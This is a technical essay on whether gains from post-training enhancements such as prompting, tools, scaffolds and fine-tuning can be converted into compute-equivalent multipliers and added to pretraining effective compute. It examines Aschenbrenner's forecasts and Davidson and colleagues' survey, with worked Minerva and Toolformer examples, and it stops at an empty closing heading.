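# Whether post-training multipliers can be added to pretraining effective compute

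## Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute is a measure that AI forecasters use to put several kinds of progress into one unit. It starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and scales that number up to credit better methods. A method that gets the same result from a third of the operations triples the effective compute. Some forecasters, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, count three sources of progress: more computing power, more efficient training, and improvements made to a model after its main training run. They express each as a power of ten and add the exponents. The third source is hard to include because a better prompt or access to a web browser does not obviously amount to a quantity of computation.

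### Training compute as a yardstick

Developers train a language model in stages, traditionally the largest of which is pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training then refines the base model through supervised fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones).

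Forecasters tend to use "post-training" more loosely than engineers do, counting anything that raises performance after pretraining as a post-training enhancement. This includes fine-tuning, better prompts, access to a calculator, a "scaffold" (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), and a procedure that collects a hundred answers and submits the best. Some of these use compute once, during development, while others raise the inference compute, which is the computation the model uses each time it answers.

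Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a standard approximation for the 809 models in their data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and a factor of x is log₁₀(x) OOMs, so a factor of 100 is 2 OOMs and a factor of 3 is about 0.48. Adding OOMs is the same operation as multiplying gains, because multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so any objection to one also applies to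 the other.

Training compute can be used to measure what a model can do because the two are linked by regularities called scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute, over several orders of magnitude. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. Benchmark scores also rise with compute, though less regularly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, with developer and release period held fixed. A model that scored 50% would then score roughly 69%.

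How well training compute predicts capability depends on which models one compares. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and their data stop in March 2025. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined thousands of models and found that larger base models often score below smaller ones. Among post-trained models, the upper range of scores rises much more consistently with pretraining compute. The relation between training compute and capability therefore partly reflects what developers manage to get out of a model after pretraining, so a scaling curve drawn through released models already includes some of the effect of post-training.

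### Effective compute

An early definition of effective compute comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute was needed each year to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The best method needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet by 2018 and 44 times less by 2019. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied this growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain and concluded that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million times.

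In general terms:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

If a developer has 10 times the compute of an earlier project and methods 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 30 times the earlier project's, or 1 + 0.48 ≈ 1.5 OOMs. This means the earlier team would have needed 30 times the compute it had to match the new model with the old methods. In this thought experiment, Hernandez and Brown allow the earlier team to add compute, parameters and data, and to do some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

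Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, and the horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the multiplier. If the multiplier is measured at exactly the new model's scale, then multiplying it by the model's training compute gives, by definition, the compute the old method would have needed to reach the same capability.

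It becomes an assumption when someone measures the multiplier in one setting and uses it in another. Hernandez and Brown measured their multiplier of 25 at the accuracy of a 2012 image classifier, then applied it to the largest runs of 2018, which included game-playing systems. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest and described the two trends as "somehow multiplicative". They also warned that separate efficiency gains may combine in a non-linear way that is hard to predict.

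The efficiency multiplier is also less certain than the FLOP count. Analysts can calculate FLOP from the size of a model and its data if the developer discloses them, but they have to estimate the multiplier by fitting curves to an incomplete record of past models. For the pretraining of language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 0.45 OOMs. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Later estimates vary even more widely. When a writer for Epoch AI collected them, their error bars together ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

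### The compute-equivalent gain

Efficient training methods fit this scheme naturally because they are designed to save compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., December 2023) proposed a way to include other enhancements by measuring their compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

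1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p\*, of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p\*.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

The models should be compute-optimal throughout, meaning that the developer has split the budget between model size and data in the way that gets the most out of it. If f is the curve that relates training compute to performance without the enhancement, the whole procedure fits in one line:

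CEG = f⁻¹(p\*) / C

This is again a horizontal distance between two curves, which is why the result comes out in the same unit as the efficiency multiplier.

One of their cases shows how the CEG is calculated. Researchers improved a "verifier", a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. They trained it on human judgements of each step in a solution, whereas earlier versions had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute, using the older kind of verifier, had scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20) ≈ 8. The CEG is therefore about 8, though this estimate depends on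 only two data points and the assumption of linearity.

Davidson and colleagues point out that one could also define the gain in reverse, as the compute a developer saves by using the enhancement while keeping performance the same. The two definitions agree only if the factor is the same at both scales.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for pairs in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller's. That ratio is usually only a lower bound on the gain. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with a verifier choosing among 100 attempts, beat the 175-billion-parameter version on school mathematics problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times the compute, and nobody had tested a bigger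 one, so the result shows only that the gain is greater than that.

They sorted the enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection (generating several answers and picking one) and data generation (creating better fine-tuning data). The table gives one example of each from their results.

| Type | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
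|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on failures | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
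| Solution choice | Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Orca: fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the pretraining compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The increase in inference compute ranged from none to a hundredfold or more.

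These figures date from 2023 and come mostly from models of the GPT-3 generation. In particular, the finding that post-training takes little compute no longer holds in general. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from its own scaling law that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises as the total compute budget grows.

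"Lower bound" also sounds more cautious than the method was. Where a benchmark offered several valid pairs, Davidson and colleagues kept the one with the highest ratio unless they had a specific reason to reject it. The original researchers also had an incentive to report benchmarks on which their technique did especially well. Two of the 13 estimates compare models from different families, which differ in more than compute. The LATS figure depends on outside guesses at the training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published. Davidson and colleagues say they lack high confidence in any single number but think the estimates are informative in aggregate, which seems about right. Together, the estimates suggest that techniques of this kind were worth roughly one OOM on the tests where they helped, with wide uncertainty.

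*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) provides a cleaner measurement. The researchers pretrained models at several compute budgets, fitted a curve to their unaided scores on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and then let the models look things up in the pretraining data while answering. At the largest scale, lookup raised scores as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 2.88. This result covers one technique on one test, so it does not overturn the survey, but it uses a fitted baseline rather than whichever two models a paper happened to include.

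The CEG is undefined for some enhancements. An agent scaffold may let a model carry out a task that no bare model can attempt, such as running a chemistry experiment through laboratory equipment, so no C′ gives the same performance without the scaffold. The CEG can also mislead when extra pretraining barely improves a benchmark score. The curve f is then nearly flat, so even a small improvement corresponds to an enormous C′, and the high CEG is due more to the benchmark than to the enhancement.

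Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not mean that the enhancement is as useful overall as five times the training compute. More pretraining tends to improve a model at a wide range of things, whereas learning to use a calculator improves it at arithmetic.

Forecasters have nevertheless multiplied pretraining and post-training gains together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grew between 100,000 and a million times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or nearly ten million times with post-training enhancements included. For the current pace, it uses more than 10 times a year from pretraining and a further 3 times from post-training, the second figure being an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic. In the small example above, a CEG of 5 would give a total of 10 × 3 × 5 = 150, or about 2.2 OOMs. The multipliers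 share a unit, so they can be multiplied arithmetically, but the result is correct only if the earlier team, using its old methods and no enhancement, would have matched the new model's capability with 150 times its original compute.

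## The argument for adding post-training gains to the count

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a prominent example of the three-part count. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, argues that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He estimates how many OOMs separated GPT-2 (2019) from GPT-4 (2023) and asks whether the next four years will bring a similar number. He compares the first jump to a preschooler growing into a smart high-school student. He thinks a second jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform experts with PhDs.

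### What Aschenbrenner counted

Aschenbrenner estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year and that better algorithms add about another 0.5. He calls the third source "unhobbling", meaning techniques that release abilities a base model already has but cannot readily use. Here he gives a description, "from chatbot to agent", where the other two sources have a rate. His totals look like this:

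| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Compute and algorithms together | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The algorithmic efficiency row covers only improvements that produce better base models. Prompting, tools, scaffolds and training on human feedback count as unhobbling.

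Aschenbrenner's evidence for unhobbling comes in several units, and only chain-of-thought prompting has a value in effective compute. It could be worth more than 10 times the effective compute, though that figure applies only to mathematics and reasoning problems. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. An agent scaffold raised GPT-4's success rate from about 2% to between 14% and 23% on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks. Updates to GPT-4 after its release raised its score from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. Aschenbrenner describes a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as a large efficiency gain but gives no multiplier for it, and he gives no figure for tools.

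His remarks on combining the three sources are not entirely consistent. He introduces the count by proposing to "trace the scaleup for each in units of effective compute". Later he concedes that unhobbling is hard to measure in those units, though he judges its gains to be at least roughly similar in size to those from compute and from algorithms. He also suggests that algorithmic progress, including unhobbling, may account for most of the current gains, a comparison that requires a common unit. His main chart shows only the growth of base models, without unhobbling. Another chart, which he labels a rough illustration, divides progress among all three sources.

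Aschenbrenner attempts one explicit conversion from computation per problem to pretraining compute. In 2021 Jones found that a program playing the board game Hex could trade about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play for 1 OOM of extra training compute. Aschenbrenner reasons that if language models followed a similar rule, 4 more OOMs of computation per problem might be worth 3 OOMs of pretraining. (Jones's ratio would give 3.3.) In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the same 4 OOMs at almost 3.5. The difference between 3 and 3.5 is a factor of about three in compute, which suggests he meant the figure loosely. Adding the 3 OOMs to his forecast would have raised his best guess from 5 OOMs to 8, but he does not add them.

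Aschenbrenner's forecast doesn't depend on adding unhobbling gains to base-model growth. He compares 4.5–6 OOMs of past growth in base models with about 5 OOMs of future growth, and separately compares the last round of unhobbling with the next. The second comparison only requires the next round to matter about as much as the last, however much compute each is equivalent to. He also separates the two in the interview, where he says that scaling alone brings the second jump and that unhobbling turns the resulting models from chatbots into agents.

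### How later readers counted unhobbling

Readers have filled in the missing number differently. The independent *Summary of Situational Awareness* counts unhobbling as part of the 3–6 OOMs expected by 2027, along with larger budgets, better chips and better algorithms, whereas the original essays count it on top of those OOMs. Another summary attributes to Aschenbrenner an estimate of about 2 OOMs for unhobbling between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That figure does not appear in his written argument and may have come from the rough illustration.

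A third reader, who set out in June 2025 to check the forecasts against public data, described compute, algorithms and unhobbling as three drivers worth half an OOM a year each, which "stack" to roughly one OOM a year. But three such drivers would add up to 1.5 OOMs a year, and compute and algorithms alone account for one. Over four years, the two rates differ by 2 OOMs, or a factor of 100. The same reader estimated the actual pace of unhobbling at about 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9. The reader offered this as a heuristic, calculated by multiplying the typical gain from training techniques by the typical gain from techniques used at inference. The estimate can't be evidence that such gains multiply, because the reader assumed they do when calculating it.

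### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner never sets out a formal argument for adding unhobbling to the total, and his own wording qualifies parts of it, as when he limits the gain from chain of thought to mathematics and reasoning. But anyone who does add a post-training figure to the count is relying on something like this:

1. Every post-training enhancement has a compute equivalent, an amount of extra pretraining that would improve performance as much.
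2. The equivalent is the same factor on every task relevant to the forecast.
3. It is the same factor for models of every size in the forecast.
4. Enhancements share a baseline, and their factors multiply when developers combine them, with no overlap.
5. Enhancements cost nothing in other resources, such as inference compute, or the forecaster counts those costs separately.
6. Total effective compute predicts the capability that the forecaster cares about.

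If all six hold, a forecaster can convert each gain to OOMs and add it to the OOMs from compute and algorithms.

A gain measured in model size doesn't determine how much compute to add, because training compute also depends on the amount of data. Aschenbrenner's figure for training on human feedback, a factor of 100, is a ratio of model sizes. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 100 times the compute, or 2 OOMs. But developers who follow the Chinchilla scaling laws, which he uses elsewhere in the essay, increase the data in proportion to model size. The larger model would then take 10,000 times the compute, or 4 OOMs.

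### When the sum is exact

The premises about tasks, sizes and combinations can be written as two equations. Let Pₜ(C, S) be the performance on task t of a model with training compute C and a set of enhancements S. The first requirement is that each set has a single multiplier, m(S), such that

Pₜ(C, S) = Pₜ(m(S) × C, none)

for every relevant task t and every amount of compute C in the range of the forecast. In words, the enhanced model performs exactly as well as an unenhanced model trained with m(S) times the compute. The multiplier carries no subscript t and does not depend on C, so one number has to work everywhere. For any single task and scale, it is the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues defined.

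The second requirement concerns combinations. For any two sets S and R that have no enhancement in common,

m(S and R) = m(S) × m(R)

Now let E be the effective compute of a model with enhancements s₁ to sₙ. By the first equation, E = m(S) × C. By the second, m(S) is the product of the separate multipliers. Taking logarithms gives

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ m(s₁) + … + log₁₀ m(sₙ)

This is the sum that forecasters want. If better pretraining algorithms meet the same two requirements, one of the terms can represent them, and the sum then includes all three parts of Aschenbrenner's count. In the earlier example, this calculation turned factors of 10, 3 and 5 into 2.2 OOMs.

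On a graph of performance against the logarithm of training compute, the first equation means that an enhancement shifts the curve the same distance at every scale and for every task. The second means that two enhancements together shift the curve by the sum of their separate shifts.

The second equation does not follow from the first. Two techniques that correct the same mistakes could each have a constant multiplier of 10, on all tasks and at all scales, and still have a joint multiplier of only 10. The second equation does follow from the stronger assumption that an enhanced model is interchangeable with a larger one in every respect, including how it responds to further enhancement. In that case, a model with S and R performs like a model with m(S) times the compute and only R, which in turn performs like an unenhanced model with m(R) × m(S) times the compute. So a forecaster who multiplies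 gains measured one at a time assumes either that the techniques happen not to interact or that they act like extra pretraining.

### What goes wrong when a premise fails

An enhancement with no compute equivalent, such as a scaffold for a task that no bare model can attempt, can't be added to the sum. When performance barely changes with compute, an enhancement's compute equivalent is poorly determined.

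If the multiplier differs between tasks, each task has its own total. Suppose a calculator multiplies a model's effective compute by 100 for arithmetic and does nothing for essay writing. The right addition is then 2 OOMs for arithmetic and zero for essays. A forecaster who weights the two tasks equally would add 1 OOM, which is wrong for both. Other weightings would give other figures between zero and 2, so a single total depends on the forecaster's choice of weights as well as on the model.

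A different error arises when a gain varies with model size, because forecasters measure it on today's models and apply it to much larger ones. If an enhancement is worth a factor of 10 now but only 3 for a model with 1,000 times the compute, adding today's gain gives the larger model 3 + 1 = 4 OOMs, when the correct figure is about 3.5. Forecasters can also underestimate the gain if large models use a technique better than small ones do.

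Multiplying the separate gains from enhancements overstates the total if the enhancements overlap and understates it if they depend on each other. For example, a planning scaffold and tools might each achieve little alone but together let a model finish a project. Because of these interactions, the baseline for each measurement also matters. If one team measured its gain against a raw base model and another against a chatbot that already had the first team's technique, the two factors describe successive steps. If both teams started from the base model, neither has measured the techniques together.

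The equations leave out running costs. An enhanced model may match one trained with 10 times the compute only by writing out long chains of reasoning, which makes each answer expensive. Some extra expense is fair, because the larger model would also cost more to run. Aschenbrenner notes that under the Chinchilla scaling laws, model size, and with it the cost of inference, grows with the square root of training compute, so 10 times the training compute means roughly three times the running cost. If the enhancement instead multiplies the running cost by 10, the enhanced model is about three times as expensive to use as the larger model it matches. That difference matters a good deal for estimating how many AI researchers a company could run at once, as Aschenbrenner does in his next chapter, though it may not matter for judging whether any AI system can solve a given problem.

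The last premise, that the total predicts the relevant capability, can fail even if every multiplier is right. Forecasters have to learn from past models how much capability an OOM adds, and GPT-4 benefited from unhobbling as well as scale. Suppose that base models improved by 5 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and will do so again, and that unhobbling adds 2 OOMs in each period. Both periods then total 7 OOMs, so the next jump should equal the last. But a forecaster who includes unhobbling only in the future total will compare 7 OOMs with 5 and predict that the next jump will be 40% larger than the last. The *Summary*'s reading creates the same mismatch, since it includes unhobbling in the future range while Aschenbrenner's past range of 4.5–6 OOMs excludes it.

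### The case for a common unit

Soon after the essays appeared, one critic objected that the OOM was a made-up unit. The critic accepted orders of magnitude in general but complained that Aschenbrenner used the term for computing power, better algorithms and growing capability, and often left unclear which he meant. The critic agreed that chain of thought and scaffolds improve models but saw no reason to expect exponential improvement from them, and so no reason to measure them in orders of magnitude. Another reader replied that compute can be measured by the number of operations, algorithms by the fraction of those operations still needed for the same result, and unhobbling by the increase in operations that would have brought the same improvement. The critic answered that some of this was measurable but the whole was not.

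The reply seems right about the definitions. A factor of 10 in training compute is a clear quantity, and a technique can be worth that much on a given test whether or not similar techniques keep arriving. But defining the gain from each source does not guarantee that it is the same for all tasks and scales, or that the gains can be combined. The total is well defined only if the two equations above hold, and the critic had reason to doubt that anyone had shown that they do.

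The practical argument for adding post-training gains is that a count without them misses large improvements in what models can do. Aschenbrenner cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on a set of tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of them. With the post-training it had at release, the model completed 20%, and later post-training, tools and scaffolds raised this to nearly 40%. All three figures come from the same base model, so a count of pretraining compute and algorithms would show no progress between 5% and 40%. A forecaster who relied on that count would predict useful AI agents much too late.

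Leaving post-training gains out of the product amounts to estimating their multiplier as 1, which is probably a poor estimate. Aschenbrenner summarises the survey by Davidson and colleagues as showing gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. If the true figure for some forecast lies in that range, a guess of 12 is wrong by a factor of at most 2.5, while leaving the gain out is wrong by a factor of at least 5. This is a good reason to include some estimate, but it is weaker support for any particular number, because the survey looked at techniques on tests where they helped, and a forecast about AI research or office work concerns other tasks.

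Defenders can also point out that the algorithmic term, which forecasters add with less hesitation, isn't constant either. Aschenbrenner credits the Chinchilla scaling laws with an efficiency gain of more than 3 times at about the size of GPT-3, and a larger gain for larger models. This gain therefore isn't the single multiplier that the equations strictly require, but it would be odd to leave it out of a history of AI progress. Exact equality is too much to require of any term in the count, so a forecaster can reasonably ask how large the errors are compared with the growth being forecast.

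Suppose a forecaster adds three enhancements and knows each multiplier to within a factor of 2, on all relevant tasks and at all relevant sizes. Each multiplier can then be off by up to 0.3 OOMs, and the total by at most 0.9 if the enhancements don't interact. In a forecast of 5 OOMs over four years, that is an uncertainty of about nine months, which most forecasters would accept. In a twelve-month forecast, where compute and algorithms together contribute about 1 OOM, the error could be nearly as large as the growth. And if multipliers vary between tasks by a factor of 100, as in the calculator example, the uncertainty from a single enhancement reaches 2 OOMs.

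Forecasters who accept that post-training should be included can add a range to the total, or compute separate totals for coding, mathematics and other kinds of work. They can also give unhobbling a row without a number, as Aschenbrenner did in his own totals. Leaving out the number avoids a false sum, but readers then can't tell from the totals whether a year of unhobbling adds more than a year of extra compute. Aschenbrenner makes that comparison himself when he calls the gains similar in magnitude.

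## One enhancement has different multipliers on different tasks

The second premise is that an enhancement has the same multiplier on every task relevant to the forecast. Where researchers have tried one enhancement on several kinds of test, the published results mostly contradict this. The multipliers often differ by a factor of ten, and in one well-documented case by a factor of several hundred. Part of this spread is real, since a calculator helps with arithmetic but does little for translation. Much of the rest comes from how the compute-equivalent gain converts test scores into compute.

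### How the slope sets the multiplier

Suppose the score on a benchmark rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, by b points for every tenfold increase:

P(C) = a + b × log₁₀ C

An enhancement then adds d points to the score of a model trained with compute C. To gain the same d points from pretraining alone, a developer would need compute C′, where b × log₁₀(C′/C) = d. The CEG is therefore

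C′/C = 10^(d/b)

Here d depends on how much the enhancement helps, while b depends only on how much extra pretraining helps. Because b is in the denominator of an exponent, modest differences in b can have a large effect on the CEG. An enhancement that adds 10 points has a CEG of 10 on a benchmark that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the benchmark rises only 5 points, the CEG is 100, and if it rises 2 points, the CEG is 100,000. Halving b squares the CEG. As b approaches zero, the CEG goes to infinity, even for an enhancement that adds a single point.

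The earlier verifier estimate, 200^(8/20) ≈ 8, is an instance of this formula. Davidson and colleagues compared an 8-point gain from the better verifier with a 20-point gain from 200 times the compute, which makes b about 8.7. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the verifier would still have added 8 points, but its CEG would have been 200^(8/10), or about 69. If the extra compute had added 5 points, the CEG would have been about 4,800.

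The slope can also be negative. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on eight datasets, using models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven of them the CEG was between 1.2 and 2. On Aqua, the only mathematical one, it was 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute, even though the prompt helped more on Aqua than on the others. This happened because the larger model happened to score worse than the smaller one without the prompt, so the fitted line sloped downwards. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

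### Minerva's four benchmarks

The widest documented spread comes from Minerva, a set of models that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. To build Minerva, they took Google's general-purpose PaLM models at three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) and continued training them on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They kept the equations intact when processing the web pages, because standard text cleaning often strips out mathematical symbols and formatting. They also tried majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer.

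They tested the models on four benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), OCWCourses (272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses), GSM8k (school word problems), and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). Davidson and colleagues then fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on each benchmark and read off the CEGs in the last two columns.

| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B | CEG, fine-tuning | CEG, fine-tuning and voting |
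|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 8.8% | 14.1% | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k | 4.1% | 56.5% | 16.2% | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 5 | 12 |

Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 12.6 points on MATH and 12.1 points on GSM8k, but the CEGs are 1,700 and 5. They differ because PaLM's score rises much more slowly with compute on MATH than on GSM8k. The largest PaLM took about 67 times the compute of the smallest and scored 7.3 points higher on MATH and 52.4 points higher on GSM8k, or roughly 4 and 29 points per tenfold increase in compute. Putting these slopes into the formula gives CEGs of about 1,400 and 2.6, which don't match the published estimates exactly because the result depends on how one draws the line.

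Davidson and colleagues think some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspect that the scores do not really grow in a straight line. Their summary therefore gives lower bounds, such as a gain of more than 67 from fine-tuning on the mathematics benchmarks. This caution is justified because the small Minerva beat every PaLM model on MATH, which means the estimate of 1,700 relies on extending the line beyond the data. The estimate of 1.2 million extends it much further. Even measured from the smallest PaLM, it corresponds to about 18,000 times the compute of the largest. Davidson and colleagues also note that the largest PaLM had too little training data for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it was and inflates any CEG measured against that model.

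A straight line fits especially poorly near the bottom of a scale, where scores tend to rise slowly at first and faster later. An alternative is to assume that compute adds a constant amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, which produces an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. Fitting this curve to the scores of the smallest and largest PaLM gives the small Minerva a CEG of about 220 on MATH and 6 on GSM8k. The ratio between the two benchmarks drops from more than 500 to about 35, so much of the spread came from assuming a straight line.

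Some of the difference between tasks remains even without a fitted curve. The small Minerva beat a PaLM with 67 times its pretraining compute on MATH. On GSM8k it scored 16.2%, below the 33.0% of the middle-sized PaLM, which had less than 8 times the compute. If more compute never lowers PaLM's score, the CEG is above 67 on MATH and below 8 on GSM8k, so the two differ by a factor of more than 8. The matching bound for OCWCourses is much weaker because it depends on the difference between 7.1% and 7.7%, which is about two problems out of 272.

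For voting, Lewkowycz and colleagues drew 256 solutions per problem from the two smaller models on MATH, 100 on GSM8k, 64 on OCWCourses and only 16 on MMLU-STEM. The CEGs in the voting column therefore reflect somewhat different amounts of sampling as well as different tasks.

The estimated multiplier for fine-tuning is 3.2 OOMs on MATH and 0.7 OOMs on GSM8k. Both are mathematics benchmarks, and a forecaster could reasonably use either to represent mathematical ability. The difference of 2.5 OOMs is half of Aschenbrenner's best guess for four years of combined growth in compute and algorithms.

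### Tools and retrieval

Minerva's fine-tuning was fairly broad, and it improved the small model on all four benchmarks. Narrower enhancements add a second source of variation, because d itself can fall to zero. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They compared it with OPT and GPT-3, which Davidson and colleagues estimate used about 7 and 20 times as much training compute.

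On three sets of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored between 29% and 44%, while GPT-3 scored between 10% and 20%. Toolformer also beat GPT-3 at completing statements with a missing fact, so its CEG on both kinds of task is above 20. On general-knowledge questions it beat OPT but lost to GPT-3, so its CEG there is between 7 and 20. In the last test, the model read an English passage and answered a question about it written in another language. Toolformer did better than plain GPT-J in Spanish and Vietnamese but worse in German, Chinese and Arabic. Its tools helped in every language, but the fine-tuning had lowered the model's scores in some. Davidson and colleagues count this as no gain, a CEG of 1.

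The multipliers also depend on which tools the experimenters allowed. Schick and colleagues switched off the question-answering tool for the general-knowledge questions because it would have made them trivial, and Wikipedia search for the missing facts because the statements came from Wikipedia. Both decisions were sensible, but the same model could have had quite different multipliers on the same tests with other tools allowed.

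For some tasks there is no multiplier. One of the Toolformer datasets asks questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer, which could consult a calendar, answered 27.3% correctly. GPT-J scored 3.9%, OPT 1.3% and GPT-3 0.8%, so the larger models did worse. The answer depends on today's date, which a model can't learn from text written before its training. Davidson and colleagues include temporal questions among the tasks with a CEG above 20, and a smaller model with tools did beat a larger one without them. But a lower bound implies that a true value exists, and here there probably isn't one. For the same reason, they decline to give a CEG for many agent scaffolds, including one that lets GPT-4 play Minecraft.

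Results can vary almost as much within a single kind of task. Davidson and colleagues also looked at a retrieval system that finds passages similar to the text a model is reading and uses them to predict what comes next. On one collection of text, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a model 43 times its size without it, for a CEG of 43. On another collection the CEG was 8 or 17, depending on model size. On two others, retrieval brought almost no improvement. All four tests measure text prediction, so even a forecaster interested only in that task would have no single number to use. The CEG from training on human feedback varies even more, from no gain on many language benchmarks to more than 3,900 in human preference ratings.

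### Averaging the multipliers

The average multiplier depends heavily on the kind of average. Minerva's four fine-tuning CEGs (1,700, 67, 5 and 5) have an arithmetic mean of about 444 (2.6 OOMs), a geometric mean of about 41 (1.6 OOMs) and a median of 36. With voting included, the arithmetic mean is about 300,000 (5.5 OOMs) and the geometric mean is about 675 (2.8 OOMs).

The geometric mean, 41, is the most justifiable average, because a forecaster who adds exponents should presumably average exponents too. But it is still about 8 times too high for GSM8k and MMLU-STEM and about 41 times too low for MATH. It also depends on which benchmarks are included. Removing MATH lowers it to about 12, and adding a second benchmark like GSM8k lowers it to 27.

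A forecaster could instead average the scores first and then convert the averages to compute. Over the four benchmarks, the smallest PaLM averages 7.3%, the largest 32.8%, and the small Minerva 18.4%. The straight-line formula then gives a CEG of about 6. So the same enhancement on the same four benchmarks is worth 6, 41 or 444 times the compute, depending on how the forecaster averages, and most readers of a forecast would never see that choice.

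The reason for the low figure is visible in the formula. For an average of several benchmarks, the gain in OOMs is the sum of the d's divided by the sum of the b's:

(d₁ + d₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

This equals the average of the separate gains d/b, weighted by each benchmark's slope b. GSM8k and MMLU-STEM, where PaLM improves quickly with compute, therefore count far more than MATH and OCWCourses. One advantage is that the benchmarks on which the CEG is least reliable get little weight. But the weights are still the forecaster's choice and don't follow from anything about the forecast.

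### How researchers choose benchmarks

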